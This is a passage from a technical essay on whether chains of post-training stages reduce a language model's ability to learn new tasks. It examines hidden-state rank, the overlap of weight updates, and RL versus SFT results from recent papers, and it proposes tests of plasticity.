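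On a fixed training budget, this slowdown would look like a loss of plasticity. Liu and colleagues mention that the spectrum affects gradient descent, but they don't account for this when estimating the number of examples. Optimisers such as Adam scale the step separately for each weight, which may remove part of the slowdown.

Normalisation layers are another reason, because they rescale each hidden state to a standard length before the next layer receives it. In the example, growth along the first direction raises the mean squared length from 10 to 18, assuming the mean is zero. After rescaling, the fourth direction has roughly 10/18 of its former variance in the next layer's input, so the estimated number of examples rises by a factor of 1.8. Rescaling also cancels any uniform shrinking.

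Rank still doesn't measure this effect reliably, because normalisation acts on the whole vector, including the mean. Suppose training leaves the variances at 4, 3, 2 and 1 but adds the same offset, with a squared length of 8, to every hidden state. The mean squared length is again 18 and the fourth direction is weakened just as much, but the centred participation ratio stays at 3.33.

Normalisation also treats each token separately, so if activations grow only for a few tokens where they are already very large, rank can collapse while all the other tokens reach the next layer unchanged. The next layer may also learn larger weights for a weakened direction, which could offset the weakening.

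A more direct measurement is the variance along $v$ itself, taken after the normalisation layer. Fitting a linear classifier to the base model's hidden states on examples of the future task gives a suitable $v$, and the variance along it can then be measured after each stage. If the future-task score falls while this variance holds steady, the proposed mechanism does not explain the fall.

### The terms the argument leaves out

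The cross terms can reduce variance as well as increase it. If a direction has a variance of 1 and a stage moves every token halfway towards the mean, the cross terms contribute −1 and the last term 0.25, which leaves a variance of 0.25. If the tokens move outwards by the same amount, the variance becomes 2.25. The last term is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the variance fell or rose.

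In a small update, the cross terms usually dominate. If the movement along some direction is 1% of the original spread, the cross terms can raise or lower the variance by up to 2%, while the last term adds 0.01%. The linear approximation for the movement also omits corrections that affect the covariance by about as much as the last term. The growth that the argument relies on therefore does not appear to first order.

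Variance can also spread when a stage concentrates its changes in one direction, if that direction was small to begin with. The table shows the participation ratio after one and two stages that each add 4 to a single variance, with the cross terms set to zero:

| Direction that grows | At the start | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (3, 2, 1 unchanged) | 3.33 | 2.51 | 2.05 |
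| Smallest (4, 3, 2 unchanged) | 3.33 | 3.63 | 2.95 |

The same kind of update can therefore widen the hidden states the first time and narrow them the second. This may be one reason SFT widened them in Tülu 3.1 and narrowed them in the Qwen chain.

Anyone with both checkpoints can measure $G$ by running the same texts through each and subtracting the earlier hidden states from the later ones. The expansion is then exact, and computing its terms separately along each direction shows whether reuse, shrinkage or something else changed the rank.

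### How to score the overlap of two updates

The weight change of a stage, $\Delta W$, is the matrix after the stage minus the matrix before it. A singular value decomposition splits it into pairs of directions: a right singular vector, which is an input pattern that the update responds to, and a left singular vector, which is the output direction it writes to. Singular values give the strength of each pair. Liu and colleagues take the $k$ strongest left singular vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$ and define the overlap between stages $t$ and $s$ as

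$$\Omega(t,s)=\frac{1}{k}\left\lVert Q_t^{\top}Q_s\right\rVert_F^2$$

With $k=1$, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the two output directions. Let the first update write along (1, 0):

| Second update writes along | Angle | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 45° | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 180° | 1 |

The last row shows that the score ignores sign, so an update that exactly undoes the previous one has an overlap of 1 with it. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous when updates have more than one direction. Two updates with $k=2$ score 0.5 if they share one direction and are orthogonal in the other, or if both pairs of directions are 45 degrees apart.

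Two random subspaces of $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average overlap of $k/d$. The adapters in the Qwen chain have rank 16 and the model's hidden states have 1,536 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01 for a matrix that writes to the hidden state. It is about 0.06 for the key and value matrices, which have 256 outputs. The reported scores are well above both values.

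However, even unrelated stages may overlap more than chance predicts, because any two updates to the same pretrained matrix could favour its most responsive outputs. Two more useful baselines are the overlap between runs of one stage with different seeds and the overlap between two unrelated stages trained separately from the same checkpoint. It is unclear what the score of 0.24 for general SFT refers to, since no stage comes before it in the chain.

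Another measure is the cosine between the two weight changes, with each flattened into a single list of numbers. Its sign shows whether the changes point in similar or opposing directions, and its value also depends on which input patterns the updates respond to. If two updates write to the same output direction but respond to perpendicular input patterns, their overlap score is 1 and their cosine is 0, so it is best to report both.

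### Reinforcement learning after SFT

In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) used the cosine to compare SFT with the stage that follows it. They studied public checkpoints from 12 training chains, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The later stages were mostly reinforcement learning, with some DPO.

Qi and colleagues first wrote each weight change in the coordinates given by the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix, which pairs input directions with output directions. This divides the change into three parts. The diagonal part strengthens or weakens existing pairs, the off-diagonal part connects existing inputs to different outputs, and the remainder lies outside the pretrained directions. They then compared the off-diagonal parts.

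In all 12 comparisons, the cosine between the changes made by SFT and those made by the later stage was below 0.008. Random changes to a large matrix are also almost perpendicular, so Qi and colleagues calculated the cosines expected by chance for matrices of the same shapes. Six of the 12 cosines were significantly negative, three were weakly positive and three were indistinguishable from chance. The later stage therefore used mostly new combinations of inputs and outputs, and sometimes reversed a little of what SFT had done.

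The updates were more alike when different teams had trained SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) separately from the same base model. Excluding one outlier, the cosines ranged from 0.009 to 0.146, all small but above chance. Without an earlier SFT stage, RL may have to teach the model some of what SFT would have taught it.

The outlier, a pair of Qwen3-14B models, had a cosine of 0.98, which is probably an artefact. Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning hardly affects the direction of an update when data and compute are matched. But they subtracted the weights of Qwen3-14B, and *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point of these models. If that is right, both "updates" contain the whole difference between Qwen3-14B and its base.

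The update sizes fit this explanation. The RL update has a relative size of 0.0825 and the SFT update 0.084. If the RL run barely moved the weights and both updates include the same wrong offset, their cosine should be about 0.0825/0.084, or 0.98. An 8B agent model whose base and finished versions the two papers list the other way round also has a suspiciously large RL update, at 0.081. The other RL runs that start from a base model have updates of 0.001 to 0.005.

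The sequential result does not depend on this pair, and it counts somewhat against the idea that stages keep reusing the same directions. But it doesn't contradict the overlap scores in the Qwen chain, which come from successive SFT stages trained with LoRA and compare only output directions. Computing $\Omega$ on the checkpoints of Qi and colleagues would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

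### Does the weight matrix itself narrow?

Zhu and colleagues measured how far each kind of training rotates the strongest directions of the weight matrices and how much it changes the singular values. To measure rotation, they computed the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the top $k$ singular vectors before and after training. $\Omega$ is the average of the squared cosines of these angles. In a Qwen3-8B chain, RLVR barely changed the singular values and rotated the leading directions only slightly, whereas SFT rotated them much more and also changed the singular values.

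Qi and colleagues describe both SFT and reinforcement learning as almost preserving the spectrum, partly because they rely on a less sensitive measure. They treated the ordered singular values as a vector and found a cosine of at least 0.9999 between the base and trained models, but the largest values dominate that cosine. Their stricter measure agrees better with Zhu and colleagues' results. In the same Qwen3-8B chain, the largest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the largest singular value, averaged 8.6% after SFT and 0.02% after reinforcement learning.

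Much of this contrast may reflect the size of the updates. SFT changed this model's weights by 29% of their overall size, while reinforcement learning changed them by 0.2%. A small update can't turn well-separated directions far, whatever objective produced it. To show that the objective matters, one would have to compare updates of equal size, for example by scaling the SFT update down.

Zhu and colleagues found evidence that the base model influences which weights RL changes. They compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5B model with different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 0.43 expected by chance. When they rotated or permuted the weights of certain layers in another model without changing what it computed, the overlap between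 runs in those layers dropped to chance.

Runs can change the same weights without changing the same directions, since the changes may have different signs and sizes. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers hides small changes to large weights, so small weights are more likely to register as changed in every run. These five models were trained in parallel, so comparing them can't tell us what happens when one RL stage follows another.

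A stable weight spectrum doesn't guarantee stable hidden states either. Suppose the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, and a weight matrix doubles the component along the first and leaves the second unchanged. The outputs then have variances of 16 and 1, and a participation ratio of 1.12. If training rotates the matrix so that it doubles the second component instead, both output variances are 4 and the ratio rises to 2, even though the singular values are still 2 and 1.

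### How few directions does one stage use?

Reusing the same directions across stages narrows the hidden states fastest if each stage concentrates its changes in a few directions. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that a single direction per weight matrix is enough to reproduce almost all the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. They kept only the strongest pair of singular vectors from each matrix's update, scaled this reduced update up to the size of the full one and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model recovered more than 99% of the trained model's performance.

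The strongest pair makes up only 19.3% of the size of the RL update (less than 4% in squared size), so the researchers had to enlarge it about fivefold. Several other pairs also recovered much of the gain when tested alone. One direction is therefore enough to produce the new behaviour, but the RL update isn't confined to it, and the rest of the update can still affect the hidden states.

Results for other methods vary widely. The table gives the strongest pair's share of the update and the accuracy on MATH-500 that it recovered, relative to the fully trained model:

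| Training | Share of update size | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| Distillation on fixed answers | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 7.7% | 2.5% |

Distillation on fixed answers had a more dominant pair than DPO but recovered almost nothing from it, so concentration in the weights poorly predicts how many directions the new behaviour needs. SFT recovered only 12.3% with the strongest half of its directions.

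These results make the proposed mechanism harder to apply to full SFT on reasoning, where the updates are large but spread out. RL updates are more concentrated, but they are very small and mostly perpendicular to the SFT update before them. Safety tuning seems more likely to produce concentrated, repeated changes.

### Is there a safety subspace?

There is a simple geometric case for expecting safety updates to be low-rank. In a linear layer, one training step changes the weights by

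$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_i \delta_i x_i^{\top}$$

where $x_i$ is the layer's input for token $i$, $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and $\eta$ is the step size. If every harmful prompt calls for the same change in the output, a push towards the opening words of a refusal, all the $\delta_i$ are multiples of one vector $\delta$. The sum then reduces to $\delta$ times a single combination of the inputs, which is a matrix of rank one. Real refusals vary, so the update will have more directions than this, but perhaps far fewer than training on long solutions to varied problems.

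Low rank doesn't make these directions specific to safety. General instruction tuning could affect the same outputs, because it also teaches a model how to open an answer and when to ask for more information. In the Qwen chain, safety SFT has the highest overlap score of the four SFT stages before the refresh, which suggests that it shares directions with other stages, since a stage with its own subspace should overlap little with the others.

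Narrow data of any kind could also produce a low-rank update. A useful control is to train the model to give a fixed, harmless reply to questions about cooking. If that update is as low-rank as the safety update, the low rank reflects the repetitive answers and is weak evidence about safety.

One can test whether safety training uses a distinct subspace by training two safety updates on different data and one general instruction update, all from the same checkpoint. If it does, the two safety updates should overlap clearly more with each other than with the general update, in both input patterns and output directions. If all three overlap about equally, the safety update may still be low-rank, but it uses directions that other training also uses. A later stage could then strengthen or weaken refusals through those shared directions, and only a signed comparison would show which.

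## How to test whether a model has become harder to train

Overlapping updates and narrow hidden states are a practical problem only if the model then learns its next task more slowly or less well. The direct way to find out is to train it on a new task and compare its progress with the base model's. A fair test has seven steps:

1. Choose a task that no stage of the chain has trained and that the base model can learn.
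2. Fix the budget: the examples, the number of steps and, for RL, the number and maximum length of sampled answers.
3. Carry over only the weights, and start with a fresh optimiser.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, choosing from the same set of values.
5. Put the base model through the same test.
6. Score each checkpoint before training starts, and subtract that score from the later ones.
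7. Repeat the test with several seeds, and report the whole learning curve.

### What each step rules out

If the post-training stages already included Python exercises, a coding test would measure practice as well as plasticity. A new task avoids this, but the base model must be able to learn it within the training budget. Otherwise, a later checkpoint's failure to learn it wouldn't show that post-training had reduced plasticity.

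A fixed training budget stops one checkpoint from doing better only because it trained for longer. The limit on answer length also needs checking, because a model that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it answers, which lowers its score even if it could learn the task well.

The fresh optimiser matters because Adam, the usual choice, divides the step for each weight by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If that average carries over from the last stage, the first steps on the new task are the wrong size, and the test result depends on the old optimiser state as well as on the model.

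Even with a fresh optimiser, a learning rate can suit one checkpoint but not another. For example, a unit's output might depend on the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, which is 1 both when $a=b=1$ and when $a=0.1$ and $b=10$. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, so the product changes by about $2\eta$ in the first case and $10.1\eta$ in the second. Two models that give identical answers can therefore learn at very different speeds, and choosing a better learning rate may remove most of the gap.

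Comparing two checkpoints shows which one learns a new task faster, but without the base model to compare against, it doesn't show whether either has lost some of its ability to learn. A checkpoint may learn slowly because the task is slow to learn for any model of that size.

Subtracting a checkpoint's starting score from its final score shows how much it learned during the test. A checkpoint that goes from 40% to 60% ends higher than one that goes from 10% to 50%, but it has learned less. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain, the future-task score is the score after training, so part of its fall may reflect lower starting scores. Gains can also mislead, because a model that starts at 90% can gain only 10 points. It helps to report both the final score and the gain, and to choose a task on which the checkpoints start at similar levels.

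The whole learning curve is needed because a checkpoint that learns slowly may still catch up before the training budget runs out. For each seed, every checkpoint should be trained on the same examples in the same order, so that the results can be compared in pairs. A sign-flip test then measures how often randomly assigning signs to the paired differences would give an average as large as the observed one. As with the null band, the number of repeats limits how low the p-value can go. The minimum is 0.25 with three pairs and 0.008 with eight. These seeds repeat only the test, so, like resampled probe texts, they cannot replace repeated runs of the post-training stage.

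### RL on a second task after RL on a first

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic failure. It compares plain RL with its own method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), which puts part of the learning into prompts. In FST, RL updates the weights as usual, but every six steps a prompt optimiser called GEPA also revises the instructions that accompany each problem. A separate model, GPT-5.2, reads some of the trained model's attempts, diagnoses the mistakes and proposes edits. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems, and RL continues with those prompts. Task-specific advice can stay in the prompts, so less of it has to be stored in the weights.

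In the first phase of their plasticity test, they trained a model on maths or physics, either with plain RL or with FST. In the second phase, both versions got a fresh run of plain RL on HoVer-hard, a fact-checking task. The model reads a claim and a summary of documents from an initial search, then writes another search query to find the Wikipedia articles still needed to check the claim. The second phase lasted 400 steps:

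| First task | HoVer-hard after plain RL | HoVer-hard after FST |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there | Close to a run from the base model |
| Physics | 19.9% | 24.2%, still rising |

The physics result does not clearly show that the model became harder to train. Elsewhere in the paper, plain RL on HoVer-hard directly from Qwen3-8B peaked at 19.7%, almost the same as the 19.9% after physics training. By this comparison, physics training with plain RL did little harm and FST helped somewhat. The comparison is rough because the runs may differ in length.

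Tiwari and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks in one uninterrupted run, with 200 steps on each. The tasks were HoVer, then CodeIO, which asks for the output of a Python function, then multiple-choice physics. On CodeIO, plain RL gained 2.6 points, from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while FST gained 21.3 points to reach 39.8%. Plain RL then partly recovered on physics.

This gap doesn't isolate plasticity, because FST kept improving its prompts during the CodeIO stage, and prompts can account for much of its score. In a separate CodeIO run, weights trained with FST scored 43.1% with their prompt and 25.1% without it. The comparison also lacks the natural baseline, which is the gain that plain RL makes on CodeIO in 200 steps from the base model. Such a run had reached 39.7% by step 500, so the task is learnable, but learning may be slow at first.

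The run also did not reset the optimiser between tasks. With its default settings, Adam averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps, five times the length of a stage. If the HoVer gradients were ten times as large as the CodeIO gradients, the first CodeIO steps would be about ten times smaller than with a fresh optimiser, and the last ones still almost seven times smaller. Logging the gradient sizes would be enough to check this, without retraining a model.

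Plain RL looks better in other runs from the paper. With physics first and HoVer last, it again ended low on CodeIO, at 23.8% against 37.1% for FST, but it finished ahead on HoVer, at 49.0% against 45.6%. A model that had been through two RL stages could evidently still learn a third task. CodeIO came second in both orders, so either the task or its position could explain the stall. In a stream of six short puzzles, such as counting letters and rotating a matrix, plain RL on Qwen3-4B learned each within 100 steps, although it levelled off at 80% on one where FST reached 99.9%.

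Tiwari and colleagues attribute the advantage of FST partly to its smaller drift from the base model. But we need to check whether the maths-trained model lost its plasticity before we try to explain why.

### What a flat RL curve means

The RL runs above use GRPO with eight answers to each problem. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the problem gives no training signal.

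Successes can become too rare for RL long before they become impossible. With 32 problems per step, 400 steps give 12,800 groups of eight answers. If every problem is equally hard and an answer either passes or fails, the number of useful groups is:

| Success rate per answer | Groups with at least one success | Useful groups in 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 18% | about 2,350 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 100 |
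| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 10 |

Qwen3-8B scores about 2.5% on HoVer-hard before RL. If an earlier stage lowered that to 0.01%, RL would have almost no successful attempts to reinforce, even if the hidden states were still rich.

A model can become harder to train because it explores less. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked models through RL on maths problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but pass@256, the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling.

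Their explanation starts from a single update. Training on answer $y$ to problem $x$, with advantage $A$ and a small learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ by about

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, rewarding one correct solution makes the other less likely. The model trains only on answers it samples, so a solution that has become rare gets fewer chances to earn a reward, and nothing else raises its probability. Nguyen and colleagues showed this within maths. It is plausible that maths training also removes rare successes on a task like HoVer, but their work does not show this.

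A broken answer format has the same effect. HoVer-hard requires the search query inside a fenced code block, but plain RL used the same maths prompt throughout the first phase, and that prompt asks for the final answer in a box. If the model learned to box every answer, it could write a perfect query and still score zero.

The maths model was also unusual. Qwen3-8B was already too good at maths to show much improvement, so Tiwari and colleagues started from its base version, which they fine-tuned on maths solutions. They describe this model as noticeably weaker at following instructions. That weakness can't explain the whole result, because the FST copy had the same starting point and did learn HoVer-hard, but it may have left the plain RL copy closer to being unable to learn the task.

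A model that learns slowly should stay near its starting score, but this model's score fell to zero and stayed there. A few bad updates could have eliminated its last successful answers, after which all the advantages would be zero. All the runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so it would be worth repeating this run at lower rates and with other seeds.

### Intact skills, no progress

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) produced the same flat line in models that had every skill the task required. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 12345 into 23451, which G turns into 53451. Qu trained three small models on each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then trained them with RL on sequences of two to four operations, rewarding them only if every step was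 correct.

Some versions first received SFT on 100 or 300 worked sequences. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt before and after 150 RL updates, with the later figure averaged over three seeds:

| Model | No worked sequences | 100 sequences | 300 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
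| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The two Qwen models learned nothing from RL without worked sequences. A hundred worked sequences were enough for them to start learning from it, so their weights were clearly still trainable. A test that used only RL would have suggested a severe loss of plasticity.

Gemma learned without any worked sequences, although it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu checked the logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Anyone testing plasticity with RL should therefore first measure success over many attempts on the training problems, with the same sampling settings that RL will use.

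### Teach the same task by SFT

SFT supplies correct answers, so it does not depend on the model finding them. To separate missing successes from a more general difficulty in learning, train the same checkpoint on the same task by SFT, and do the same with the base model. The combinations point to different causes:

| RL compared with base | SFT compared with base | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
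| Slower | About as fast | Too few successful answers, or the wrong format |
| Slower | Slower | A broader loss of plasticity |
| About as fast | Slower | Difficulty with the supplied answers, perhaps because of their style |

The dataset itself or an unrelated model is a better source of answers than the base model, which would learn its own answers more easily than a later checkpoint would. For HoVer, one could build the target queries from the titles of the articles that each claim requires.

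SFT can also be too easy a test, since a few steps may teach the model the code block and a handful of phrases. The final measure should therefore include whether the queries find the right articles, not only the training loss. If SFT works, RL can be restarted from the resulting checkpoint, and progress there would be good evidence that the earlier RL run had lacked successful answers. Another useful check is to count the outputs that contain a code block and rescore the rest with a more lenient parser, which takes minutes and needs no training.

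Tiwari and colleagues' maths result shows that this model could not learn HoVer-hard by this RL procedure, which may be all a developer with a fixed pipeline needs to know. But they report no SFT control, so the result is only weak evidence that the weights or hidden states had lost the capacity to learn the task.

A lack of correct answers is unlikely to explain the CodeIO stall, because 18.5% of the model's answers were already correct when that stage began. If all problems were equally hard, about 80% of the groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers. A lack of correct answers could still be the cause if the model always solved the same few problems and never the others.

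One variant suggests that the instructions were part of the problem. Tiwari and colleagues optimised the prompt once at the start of each task and then ran ordinary RL. This variant finished at 34.2% on CodeIO, compared with 20.4% for plain RL. The result counts against leftover optimiser state as the whole explanation, because neither run reset the optimiser. However, the variant also used an optimised prompt during the HoVer stage, so the two models started CodeIO with different weights.

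An SFT control can also fail. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied maths problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. On some of these, the model's success rate was still below 10% after RL, even though it had found correct answers during training. These made up 30.2% of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written by a larger model, including 200 to the problems it had failed to learn. It improved on the other problems but not on these.

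They attribute the failure to flawed internal representations, partly because the gradients from the persistently hard problems had little in common with those from the rest. Many of the correct answers also came from wrong or incoherent reasoning, so rewarding them taught the model little that it could reuse.

These problems were hard to train on even in a single RL stage, without a long chain of earlier training stages. In a plasticity test, the base model would probably fail on them too, so subtracting its result would prevent the failure from being attributed to the chain.

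### How SFT affects later RL

The worked sequences in Qu's experiment made later RL possible, but Aphale and Liu's overtrained coding model showed that more SFT is not always better preparation. Qu also cites a study by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which checkpoints with higher SFT scores could end up weaker after the same RL. Success over many attempts and loss on held-out examples predicted performance after RL better than SFT scores did.

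SFT can therefore help by making correct answers possible and hurt by making all answers alike. Which effect is larger depends on where the model starts. For Qwen3-1.7B, RL added 38.8 points after SFT on 100 worked sequences but 23.7 after SFT on 300, mainly because the model was already at 75%. The longer SFT still led to the better final model, so comparing gains alone would be misleading.

The SFT control can also measure how an RL or DPO stage affects later SFT. This requires running it after that stage, with the checkpoint from before the stage as an extra reference.

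### Training that speeds up later learning

Earlier training can also make a model easier to train. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. In each pair, the contingent copy received rewards that depended on its answers, while the yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. The design comes from experiments on learned helplessness in animals.

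The copies played a game in which they answered A or B on each of two turns. The contingent copy got a reward 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time after any other sequence. Both copies also received a small penalty for starting with B. After 64 updates, each copy learned a new version of the game with other answer tokens, and Schulz measured its progress towards each of the four possible sequences.

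Schulz carried over only the weights, clearing the prompt and resetting Adam, and standardised the weights' scale. Each unit in the trained layers has a row of incoming weights that scales its activation and a column of outgoing weights. Doubling the row and halving the column leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters how fast it trains, as with $a$ and $b$ above. Schulz divided every row by its length and multiplied the matching column by the same number, so that differences in scale could not favour either copy.

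The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their twins, averaged over the learning curve and the four sequences (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16). On this scale, a certain reward is worth 100 points. The contingent copy was ahead in all eight pairs. The effect was 3.02 points across eight new starting checkpoints and 3.90 points in the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

Both copies came close to the maximum after 16 updates, so a test that recorded only the final score would have missed the difference. A test of current ability could even have been misleading, because on two of the four sequences the contingent copies started behind their twins but had overtaken them after four updates.

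The gap could mean that the contingent copies had become better learners or that the yoked copies had become worse ones. To distinguish these, Schulz added a reference arm. All copies rehearsed a second game during training, but the reference copies did only that, with no reward learning. The contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, while the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (interval −0.22 to 1.50), so most of the gap came from improvement in the contingent copies.

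Much of that improvement may come from consistent practice. The contingent copies answered B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while the yoked copies did so in 634. Schulz also trained further copies by SFT on the contingent copies' answers, without their rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, nearly as much as the contingent copies had.

In Experiment 2, Schulz removed this difference by writing the answers in advance. The two copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order, with two rewards in every batch of eight plays. One copy's rewards always went to B and then A, while the other's went to two plays chosen at random. Both copies then learned a three-step task by SFT, with a new format and three answer options. The copies with consistent rewards gained 8.67 more points in the first eight updates (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45),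 and they led in all 16 pairs.

Random rewards push the weights in different directions from one update to the next, while consistent rewards keep pushing them in the same direction. Schulz leaves open whether that consistency is enough to produce the benefit. Experiment 2 compares the two copies only with each other, so some of the 8.67-point difference could come from harm done by the random rewards. All of these results come from simple games, with training confined to parts of the last four layers. They do show that a stage of training can make a model learn faster than before, at least on a small scale.

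Schulz was able to forecast the advantage in the first experiment before the new task began. The forecast treats each copy as a linear model with two parts: its current answer scores $f$, and its Jacobian $J$, which records how much each score changes when each trained weight changes. For plain gradient descent, one training step would then give

$$f_{t+1}\approx f_t-\eta\,JJ^{\top}g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the answer scores. Simulating the 32 updates in this way predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points on the four sequences, and the measured advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. When both twins were given the starting checkpoint's Jacobian but kept their own answers, the predicted advantage almost vanished. Swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed it.

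The copies therefore differed in how strongly, or in what direction, a training step moved their answers. This distinction matters in practice because a developer could make up for a uniform difference in strength by raising the slower copy's learning rate. In the formula, doubling every entry of $J$ has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Schulz used one learning rate for both copies. Tuning it separately for each would show how much of the 4.02 points remains.

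## How to tell whether compression is the cause

A checkpoint that learns more slowly than the base model may have narrow hidden states, but it may also have large weights, inactive units, outputs far from the base model's, or performance that small weight changes easily disrupt. Any of these could alter how a training step changes the model's answers, and that effect predicted learning speed in Schulz's yoked experiments. These properties also tend to grow together over a long chain of post-training stages, so the useful evidence comes from cases where some change without the others.

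### Rank

The case that lower rank impairs later learning rests on the argument that a new task is harder to learn along flattened directions, and on the close correlation between rank and future-task score in the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain. The largest study that challenges this case is about pretraining. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 108 small models on the Pile, following the design of Ai2's OLMo, in six sizes from 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. The 18 models of each size differed in batch size, learning rate, number of training tokens (8 to 128 billion) and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

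One study computed the effective rank of each model's output (unembedding) matrix, then fine-tuned every model on Python code from StarCoder and on mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath. The models with the lowest fine-tuning loss tended to have a high rank, but many models with an equal or higher rank did much worse. To measure forgetting, the study tested the fine-tuned models on the Pile again. Models of the same size had similar losses there, almost regardless of their rank before fine-tuning.

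Training settings explain part of this. Larger batches raised the rank of the unembedding matrix, but pretraining loss was best at a medium batch size, so increasing the batch size further could raise rank while worsening loss. Low rank could also be harmless. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model on fewer tokens with small batches, its rank fell substantially but its loss did not deteriorate. Earlier work had attributed the deterioration of small Pythia models late in pretraining to low rank.

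The main analysis weakens the compression hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because it measured the unembedding matrix of pretrained models rather than hidden states after a chain of post-training stages. An appendix provides a closer test by repeating the analysis with the last token's hidden state in the final layer, but it also covers only pretrained models. The table shows how the effective rank of those hidden states relates to loss after fine-tuning. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, meaning that models with higher rank should have lower loss.

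| Measure | Python code | Mathematical web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The same, after removing linear effects of model size and token budget | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Extra variance in loss that rank explains | 7.1% | 3.0% |

The strong positive correlation mostly reflects model size. The remaining correlation is weak but has the sign that the hypothesis predicts. On the mathematical pages, it was −0.31 and statistically significant after controlling for all the training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues reasonably conclude that no measure of geometry reliably predicts fine-tuning on both datasets. They tested several measures in several ways, so a few significant results could arise by chance.

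The study could have missed a real effect for two reasons. The rank of the hidden states varied little between models, so there was little narrowing to test. Fine-tuning also used learning rates of roughly 0.005 to 0.014, only 10% below those of pretraining. Training at such high rates may overwrite much of what distinguished the models at the start, which would explain why they ended up so alike.

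### Large weights and inactive units

A normalisation layer can make large weights slow to train. If the layer rescales the vectors it receives to a fixed length, multiplying the weights before it by ten doesn't change its output. But a training step of length 0.1, at right angles to the weights, turns a weight vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees and one of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees. Inactive units also slow learning, because the gradient for a unit's outgoing weights is its output multiplied by an error signal. If the output is always close to zero, those weights barely change.

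In Dohare and colleagues' image networks, weights grew and units became inactive as the rank fell. Resetting little-used units helped, but that result doesn't show which change mattered.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle with newly sampled text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured the area under its loss curve and discarded the copy. They reset the optimiser before every task, which rules out leftover optimiser state as the cause.

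Practice on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn it. The 5M and 12M models declined from the first cycle, and the 83M model only after the seventh. The onset followed a power law:

$$T\approx1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

Here $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins and $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling $P$ increases $T$ by about 77%, so $T$ grows more slowly than $P$. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate far beyond the models tested to predict that the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

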